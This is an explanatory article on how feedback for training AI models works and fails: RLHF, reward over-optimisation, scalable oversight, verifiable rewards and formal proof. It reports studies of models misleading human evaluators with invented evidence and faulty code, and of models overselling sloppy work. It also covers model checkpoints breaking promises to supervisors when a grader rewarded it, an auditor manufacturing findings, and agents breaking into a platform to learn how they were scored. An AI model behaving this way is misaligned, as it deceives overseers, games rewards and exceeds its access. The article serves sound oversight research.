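# Reliable Feedback for Training AI on Tasks Beyond Human Judgement

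## Training feedback and the limits of human judgement

A language model is a program that writes text, and companies train these models largely through feedback. A person or another program scores the model's writing, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring text more likely. A *feedback source* is whatever supplies the scores, labels or corrections. The *evaluator* is the person or model that judges a particular output. The *ground truth* is whether the output is right or good, regardless of who judges it. The evaluator's verdict mostly matches the ground truth on easy work, but it is wrong more often on harder work. Because training reinforces whatever scored well, it also reinforces the evaluator's mistakes.

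### From predicting text to earning a reward

Developers first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict text. At each point in a very large body of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the fragment that came next. People do not have to grade the predictions, because the text already contains the correct answers. The resulting *pretrained model* can continue almost any document but does not reliably do what a user asks.

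In the next stage, imitation, people write requests with good responses, and the model trains on these examples by the same method of prediction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this stage instruction fine-tuning and describes it as the simplest way to adapt a model to the tasks its developers want. This stage also sets a common format for requests and responses, which the later stages reuse. Imitation is limited to tasks that somebody can do well enough to write the examples.

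Reinforcement learning removes that requirement. The model produces its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the *reward*, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The model can therefore find solutions that no demonstrator would have written. In chess, the rules determine the reward because a game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. No rules determine the reward for a task like explaining a lease to a tenant, so it has to come from another source.

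### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training feedback for most open-ended work has come from people's preferences. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set out the version of the procedure that others copied. The researchers took GPT-3, a pretrained model, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations by hired labellers. They then had the model write two answers to the same request and asked a labeller to pick the better one.

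People cannot read every answer that a model writes during training, so the researchers trained another network, the *reward model*, to predict the labellers' choices. It takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. For each comparison, training pushes down the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one the labeller passed over, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The squeezed difference is the predicted probability that a labeller would choose $y_w$. Equal scores give a prediction of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Only differences count, so a score on its own has no unit and no fixed meaning.

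In the last step, the language model answers a new request, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle runs many times without human involvement. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model drifts far from its behaviour after the imitation stage. This partly guards against over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

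Developers use a reward model, rather than having people rate every output, mainly because of cost. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that human oversight of every action would be too expensive in training and even more so once a system is in use, whereas a cheap AI judge can cover far more cases. It adds that cheap judges are less accurate than expensive oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

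Errors can arise when the labeller chooses the worse answer or when the reward model mispredicts the labeller's choice. More comparisons and a bigger reward model help reduce mispredictions, but they don't correct the labeller's mistakes. If labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will also score the wrong answer higher.

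### Doing, judging, and judging with help

A person who cannot do a task may still be able to judge a finished answer, and one who cannot judge it alone may be able to do so with help. Reinforcement learning from human feedback requires people only to judge answers, which is a major advantage because judging an answer is often much easier than producing one.

Digital signatures are the extreme case of something that is easier to check than to produce. Forging one without the secret key is practically impossible, but a computer can check one in a fraction of a second. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, used this example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). He argued that academic research also tends to be easier to evaluate than to produce.

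*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the everyday example of cleaning an office to show where checking work stops being easier than doing it. The cleaning takes an evening and a look round takes a minute. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of detailed inspection, but has time only for a glance. A cleaning robot rewarded on the basis of that glance does well by sweeping the mess under the rug. The check takes a minute because it covers only what is in plain view, and a thorough one might take as long as the cleaning did.

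In software too, finding a subtle bug in a stranger's program can take longer than writing the program, but confirming a bug that somebody has already pointed out is usually quick. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Leike, 2024) described an OpenAI trial of this idea. Judges had to tell working from failing solutions to coding tasks without running the code or writing tests, and some of them had a "critic" model that listed possible flaws. Judges with the critic did better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) found a clearer benefit in a *sandwiching* experiment, which uses tasks that specialists can do but unaided participants cannot. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant answered questions substantially better than the assistant alone, and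 better than they did themselves without it.

A model's work can also become harder to judge as it improves. In another experiment that Leike reported, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers, not for solutions that a reader could follow. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling whether a solution was right.

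More time and money would resolve some of these difficulties. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the mistakes people make through haste or inattention as tractable, but calls it a fundamental limit that people give poor feedback on hard enough examples even with complete information and plenty of time.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

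The kind of difficulty an evaluator faces depends on the task. Leike introduced the terms *crisp* and *fuzzy* in a November 2024 post in *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, defines them. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. A fuzzy task is also *hard to supervise* if human judgement of the output is systematically flawed. The researchers worry mainly about AI systems that do safety research, but the scale from crisp to fuzzy applies to any work.

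| Task | Are the criteria clear? | How well do people judge the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | Yes | Experts agree once they have checked it, which can take months |
| Saying whether a photograph shows a bus | No one can write the rule down | Almost perfectly |
| Writing an essay | No | Well enough to train on |
| Changing a program so that its maintainers accept the change | Partly: tests cover some of it | Fairly well, at the price of a maintainer's time |
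| Deciding from many studies whether a new AI system is safe to release | No | Badly, and with errors that reviewers share |

The maintainer example comes from *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 LessWrong post that treats the maintainers' decision as one of the better standards for grading fuzzy work. The post also reports anecdotally that models seem to do worse on tasks people grade by hand than on tasks a program can score.

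Vagueness alone does little harm, since people can recognise a bus without being able to define one precisely. Disagreement is harder to handle. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the field still struggles with requests on which users want different answers. A reward model that gives each answer a single score has no natural way to represent two groups with different preferences. However, wanting different answers does not make either group mistaken.

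The word "systematically" matters in the definition of hard-to-supervise tasks because adding judges reduces the effect of independent mistakes but not of shared ones. If eleven judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 92 per cent of the time, and a larger panel does better still. But if the same feature of an answer fools all eleven, the vote gives the same wrong verdict as a single judge would, and their agreement makes it look more certain.

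Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that it existed, and polling more of them in 1880 would have reinforced this view. Physicists abandoned the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and a new theory in 1905, which both provided information from outside the existing consensus.

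### AI work that few people can check

For several years these were mostly worries about future systems. During 2026 they became a practical matter in mathematics and software.

In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct, but according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard has found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". Proof is the model of a crisp task, and this one has a definite right answer, but clear criteria do not guarantee that an unaided reader can apply them in reasonable time.

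The number of papers is a separate problem. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's organisers say AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. They now limit each author to five submissions. Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) appeared in a series of posts by mathematicians and computer scientists that starts from the premise that papers now take little effort to produce but still take a lot of effort to referee. Checking a paper may well remain easier than writing one was in 2020, but it is no longer clearly easier than writing one with AI.

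At AI companies, the imbalance affects the code used to build new models. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Anthropic's engineers had already missed the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. In a retrospective test, an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of those bugs. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work exceeds what experts can understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

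Light checking matters more when errors are hard to see. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post based on its author's experience with the models, reports that they often oversell their work and make sloppy or incomplete output look good, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. Reviewers are least able to notice these problems on such tasks.

Leike's January 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. Leike credits much of the recent progress in making models behave well to the fact that researchers can still read and understand what current models produce. Leike also reports that Anthropic's research on supervising hard fuzzy tasks made little progress in 2025, and that the team does not really know why.

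### Where a better signal could come from

This research problem is called *scalable oversight*, a term whose meaning has shifted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduced it in 2016 to describe a shortage of evaluation time. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the office's owner can judge the cleaning properly given a few hours, but cannot do so for every training example. The proposed remedy was to give the robot the owner's careful judgement on a small fraction of its attempts and have it learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt, predict that judgement. In 2022 Anthropic defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. More evaluation time would not solve this later problem, as it would the original one, because even the evaluator's most careful judgement may be wrong. Scalable oversight now means methods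 that let weaker evaluators give accurate feedback to stronger systems.

The question, then, is where a training signal can come from that is more accurate than the unaided evaluator.

Researchers have proposed several different sources of feedback that don't rely solely on one person's opinion of a finished answer. A program can run code against tests, compare a number with the known answer or check a proof line by line. A program, instrument or model that accepts or rejects outputs in this way is a *verifier*. Laboratory measurements can show whether a designed protein binds its target. Forecasts can be checked against later events, and a simulation can shorten the wait, but then evaluators have to trust the simulator. In assisted judgement, a human still evaluates the answer but is given critiques or a set of smaller questions, on the theory that confirming a flaw is easier than finding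 one. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one. Researchers can also train a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels, relying on the labels to bring out knowledge the strong model already has. A model can also be trained on its own output, but the new information then has to come from whatever filters or scores that output.

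## How errors in the feedback grow during training

Every feedback source makes mistakes, but some mistakes do far more damage than others. A labeller who picks the wrong answer at random one time in five can still help to train a good model, while one who is nearly always right but consistently makes the same kind of mistake may do more harm, because training tends to push the model towards the answers that labeller wrongly prefers.

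### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that attentive labellers would choose the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time, and that one recorded choice in five is a random slip that reverses what the labeller meant. The better answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of the comparisons. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons still learns to prefer the better answer, though less strongly than it should, and the same holds for any slip rate below a half. Random slips therefore mostly add to the cost of labelling, because more labels are needed to average them out. The random error in an average of $k$ independent labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels. Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that the labellers share. If they tend to favour confident answers, the language model learns to sound confident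 whether or not it is right.

Random errors can also turn into systematic ones. Any finite set of comparisons contains coincidences. For example, the better answers might happen to use more bullet points. The reward model learns some of these patterns, and once its own training ends, it gives answers that fit them the same undeserved bonus every time. The language model can then exploit the coincidence as reliably as it could exploit a labeller's real bias.

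Even a very small systematic error in the feedback can pass to the trained model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language models as judges and gave a judge an irrelevant preference, such as one between elephants and tigers, through a sentence in its instructions. The study scored every output with two judges and split the reward into the average of the two scores and a remainder that reflected the difference between the judges. The remainder made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance, but removing it stopped the preference from passing to the trained model in both settings where this was tried. The effect was fragile, though, and in one setting rewording the judge's sentence made it disappear.

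### Selecting the highest score

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so its effect resembles picking the highest-scoring output from a large pool. *Best-of-n sampling* does this directly, since the model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

Let each candidate have a true value $V$ and a scoring error $E$, so that its score is $S = V + E$. Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. The expected true value of a candidate with score $s$ is

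$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the true value and the error. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected true value is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 points are luck. The errors average zero across the whole pool, but the winner is the winner partly because its own error was large and positive. A perfect scorer would have found a candidate worth 3.24.

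This case is fairly benign because more selection still produces better candidates, even though the score rises more than the true value. With a million candidates instead of a thousand, the winning score rises to about 6.9 and the expected true value to about 3.4.

That comfort depends on the errors following a normal distribution, in which an error of more than six standard deviations turns up about once in a billion draws. Real scoring systems sometimes fail much more badly, for example when one line of code switches off the tests that are supposed to check a program. The Cauchy distribution has a central hump like the normal curve but is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are relatively common. If the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, the winning score among 1,000 candidates is typically above 400, and the winner's expected true value is less than 0.01. Being two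 or three points better than its rivals barely helps a candidate when errors run into the hundreds.

A single flaw can have a similar, milder effect. Suppose the errors are normally distributed again, but one candidate in a hundred triggers a bug that adds ten points to its score. About ten of the 1,000 candidates trigger it, and one of them gets the highest score. Its expected true value is about 1, roughly what a scorer without the bug would get by choosing from ten candidates, so the other 990 make no practical difference. If triggering the bug also lowers true quality by two points, the winner is worse on average than a candidate picked at random.

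### False acceptance when right answers are rare

Many feedback sources only pass or fail an answer. Suppose a verifier passes 90 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The share of passed answers that are right then depends on how often the model answers correctly.

| Right answers per 1,000 | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
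| 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The verifier is identical in both rows. On the harder task there are simply many more wrong answers for it to let through. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, $t$ the share of right answers that pass and $f$ the share of wrong answers that pass, then

$$\frac{\text{right and accepted}}{\text{wrong and accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

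Harder tasks, where $p$ is small, need verifiers with a smaller $f$. To bring the share of accepted answers that are right back to 79 per cent on the harder task, the verifier would have to cut its false-acceptance rate from 10 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Accepting every right answer instead of 90 per cent of them would only raise the share from 16 to 17 per cent. However, wrong answers are also hardest to spot on harder tasks.

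Training then raises the false-acceptance rate. Suppose that the model in the second row learns to produce only the kinds of answer that the verifier accepted. It is now right 16 per cent of the time, up from 2 per cent, but the verifier's pass rate has risen from about 12 per cent to 100 per cent. The verifier now accepts every wrong answer the model still gives, so the false-acceptance rate has risen from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. A developer who measures the rate before training and assumes it will stay the same will badly overestimate how often the trained model is right.

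Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that false acceptance matters more than false rejection for training. A false acceptance reinforces flawed reasoning, whereas a false rejection only withholds a reward from a good answer. This is a good rule of thumb, with two exceptions. Many training algorithms compare the reward for each attempt with the average for a group of attempts, so a good answer that gets no reward becomes less likely. And if a verifier consistently rejects one kind of right answer, such as proofs that use an unfamiliar method, the model will learn to avoid it.

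### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known early measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge a model's answers throughout training would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of one "gold" reward model as the answers' true quality. They trained proxy reward models on the gold model's labels, then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

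To measure how far optimisation had moved a model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model $\pi$ and the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to an answer $y$, and the average runs over answers from the trained model. The divergence is zero when the models are identical and grows as the trained model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$ as the distance, the gold reward followed these curves for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL):

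$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in gold reward over the starting model. The positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The constant $\alpha$ determines the early gain, and $\beta$ determines how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce the gain. Both depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

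The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero gain at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to a $d$ of about 2.4. In the earlier example with normal errors, true value never falls, which corresponds roughly to $\beta = 0$. The downturn that Gao and colleagues measured therefore means that the errors of real reward models do more harm than independent normal noise.

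In the same experiments, RL needed more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it. Bigger language models gained less than smaller ones from the optimisation and over-optimised by about the same amount.

Developers have since adopted methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL curve also fits these methods when the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a human-written one is used in place of true reward. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Such training easily exaggerates length, but correcting for this did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

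The curves are less useful for planning how many labels to buy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect. Their experiment also treats the evaluator, a gold model, as right by definition, so it measures how badly a proxy imitates the evaluator but cannot show what happens when the evaluator is wrong.

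### Training that makes people easier to convince

Wen and colleagues studied fallible human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs to solve set problems. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

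After training, the models convinced evaluators more often but were not correct more often. The evaluators' false-acceptance rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. Nobody had tried to train the models to mislead, but on the questions they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators thought of, and their code was harder to read.

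Wen and colleagues also replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models now had no incentive to explain their answers well, and many evaluators marked those answers as "unsure". This is good evidence that the misleading behaviour came from errors in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The result also means that a fall in approval does not show that a model got worse.

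The evaluators worked under tight time limits and would presumably have caught more of the errors with more time. But people label training data under similar limits. Calculating the 24 points also required known answers, which nobody would have on a hard-to-supervise task.

### Models that aim at the grader

In all these cases, the model has to exploit an error by chance before training can reinforce that behavior. But a model that reasons about how its work is scored could exploit errors it has never encountered, if it can work out what the *grader* (the program or model that scores its work) rewards.

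Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). *Reward hacking* means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking* means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it. A simple program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking without any concept of reward. A model that decides not to rig a test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as intended.

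Since good behaviour can have either motive, watching a model do well under an accurate grader does not reveal which one is at work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

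$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often a copy's code has the feature $f$, $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the opposing party prefers the alternative. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Including an opposing party matters because a model told only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it.

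The researchers applied the method to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. On harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The gaps in how much they sided with other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The researchers then tried a conflict with higher stakes, in which a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the results:

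| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed dishonesty would be rewarded. A test with a grader that rewarded honesty would have made the late checkpoint look like the better model.

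The researchers also tested the method on versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had each trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. Another version, which Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

It is unclear how common reward-seeking is. Meinke, a co-author of the study, writes that models now show it fairly consistently. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce reward-seeking.

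The variety of the training may be part of the explanation. Suppose a trick adds 0.2 to the reward in only one training environment, while working out what the grader will reward adds 0.05 in every environment. With two environments, the trick adds more on average (0.1 against 0.05). With ten, it adds only 0.02, so the second strategy adds more. Van der Weij and colleagues formalise such pressures in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and they checked it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, also suggested that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant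 even if it starts out very rare. This is awkward for developers, who usually add variety to stop models from learning narrow tricks.

### What the common remedies leave unsolved

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, either by averaging them or by taking the lowest. This *ensemble* helps with errors that the reward models do not share. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the candidate a single scorer ranks highest is worth 2.3. If five scorers make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores raises this to about 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.24. But if the scorers share half of their error variance, averaging five gives only 2.6, and adding more scorers would never raise it above 2.65. Reward models trained on the same labellers' choices share at least the labellers' systematic errors. Taking the lowest score protects against a bad answer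 as long as one model scores it low, so it fails when all the models overrate the answer.

Another remedy is to penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. It acted more like stopping training early, and choosing when to stop requires some independent measure of true quality.

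Heavy-tailed errors weaken the penalty further. An exploit might receive a reward of 1,000 points but appear in only one in a million of the starting model's answers. If the trained model produces it in 1 per cent of its answers, the average reward rises by 10 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with about 5.9 for choosing the best of 1,000 answers. A drift limit also restricts real improvement. A model that starts out right 2 per cent of the time needs a divergence of at least 3.9 to become right every time, and learning an equally rare exploit incurs the same penalty.

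Another problem is that the reward model's predictions get worse as training makes the language model's answers less like those the reward model learned from. Elasky and colleagues note that developers typically collect human labels before training because labels are expensive, so the labels fit the model less well as it changes. New comparisons of the current model's answers can fix this, but they don't correct the labellers' own mistakes. In the study by Wen and colleagues, people accepted many more wrong answers after the model was trained, so labels collected at that point would have been less reliable than the original ones.

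Fresh labels may not remove reward-seeking either. Højmark and colleagues warn that when developers penalise a bad behaviour, a reward-seeking model may only change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It would then behave well where it expected the new check but could still misbehave elsewhere.

Changing the question put to the judge sometimes works better than adding more judges. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor, a model that investigates other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation on its own, and with both the auditor learned to cheat by manufacturing alarming findings or reporting conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, which was harder to exploit. They also had to include models without hidden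 bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The resulting auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure. For every reward except the first, Rosu and Wang had planted the hidden behaviours themselves, so they could check the auditor's findings against a known answer.

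## Checking by computation: tests, exact answers and formal proofs

Rosu and Wang had to plant their known answers, but in mathematics and programming such answers are plentiful and a program can often do the checking. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the result of the program's check as the reward, without a reward model. The name comes from work by Lambert and colleagues in 2024, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pretraining.

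### How a computed reward trains a model

The model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks them. For a problem $x$ with a known answer $a(x)$, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, write the reward for an attempt $y$ as

$$r(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{ans}(y) \equiv a(x)\big]$$

which is 1 if the final answer in $y$ is equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. Nothing else in the attempt affects the reward.

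A common update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, so the passing attempts are 0.75 above average and the failures are 0.25 below it. The update raises or lowers the probability of each attempt accordingly. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts 85 per cent of the time, so developers need hard problems that the model can still solve reasonably often.

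Such a reward can train a model to outperform the people who set it up. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so the person who writes the check does not need to know how to factor numbers.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026) make this point in terms of information in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*. A model that trains only on its own attempts cannot learn more about which answers are right, but an outside checker's verdict can add new information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model passes 2 per cent of the time. Learning from so little information per attempt is workable because computers can check millions of attempts.

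### Exact answers

The simplest check compares the final answer with an answer key, so it rewards a correct answer even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method wrongly reduces 13/34 to 1/4. Training a model on 16/64 alone would reinforce this faulty method.

Over many problems, a bad method receives less reward than a good one because it usually gives wrong answers. The harm from rewarding bad methods depends on how easily they can reach the right answer. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 20 of 1,000 problems and guesses on the rest. If the problems are multiple-choice with four options, about 245 guesses are right, and only 8 per cent of the rewarded attempts contain sound reasoning. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, about one guess is right, and the share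 rises to 95 per cent.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and a language model comparing formulas would have made mistakes, so the researchers put numbers into each formula and marked only the numerical results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right.

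Astra's results looked worse at first because the answer key contained errors. When the researchers went back to the experts about several answers marked wrong, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones in every case. If a developer had used the original key as a reward, training would have penalised right answers. The researchers found these errors by looking into disagreements between Astra and the key. If Astra had made the same mistake as an expert, their answers would have agreed and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

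Some benchmarks also mark the steps. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each physics problem a marking scheme for its sub-questions. With access to tools, four of the five models tested completed more of the problems that alter a theory's conditions, but conceptual errors and missing arguments persisted.

### Running code against tests

To check a program, developers usually run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected results. Each such comparison is a *unit test*. *Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, or of its branches, that run during the tests. High coverage means that little of the code goes untried, but a line can work on the tested inputs and fail on others. This Python function is supposed to recognise leap years:

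```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose the tests check that the function returns "true" for 2000 and 2024 and "false" for 2023. The function passes all three with 100 per cent coverage, but it gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The mistake affects three years in every 400, so even 100 tests on randomly chosen years would miss it 47 per cent of the time. A program that returned "true" for 2000 and 2024 and "false" for every other year would also pass the original tests and earn the same reward.

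Checks on *agents*, models that carry out tasks on a computer, have the same weakness. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that writes tasks together with their checks. Each check must fail on the computer's starting state and pass on a finished state that the pipeline can reach. A bad check can still meet both conditions. If the task is to rename a file, for example, a check that looks only for the new name meets them, but it also passes an agent that creates an empty file with that name. The pipeline therefore has another stage that tests whether each check matches the instruction and repairs those that do not.

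*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's key advantage. It lists only one way RLVR can fail, which is that a model finds incorrect outputs that pass, and omits false rejections like those from the physicists' answer key. Agents have also targeted the grading system itself. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that agents that broke into another company's platform seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

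### Formal proof and what Lean checks

Mathematicians leave out steps from proofs when a trained reader can fill them in, but language models also leave out steps that may not work. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who promotes computer-checked proof, told Fortune (2026) that the models tend to fill the gaps with plausible filler.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rules this out. The author writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed logical rules. The kernel catches gaps that people usually overlook. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives an example from a classic proof about randomised algorithms. One step requires $n^k 2^{-n} < 1$, where $n$ is the length of the input and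 $k$ is a fixed number. The inequality holds for long inputs, but with $k = 3$ it fails for every length from 2 to 9, so short inputs need a separate argument.

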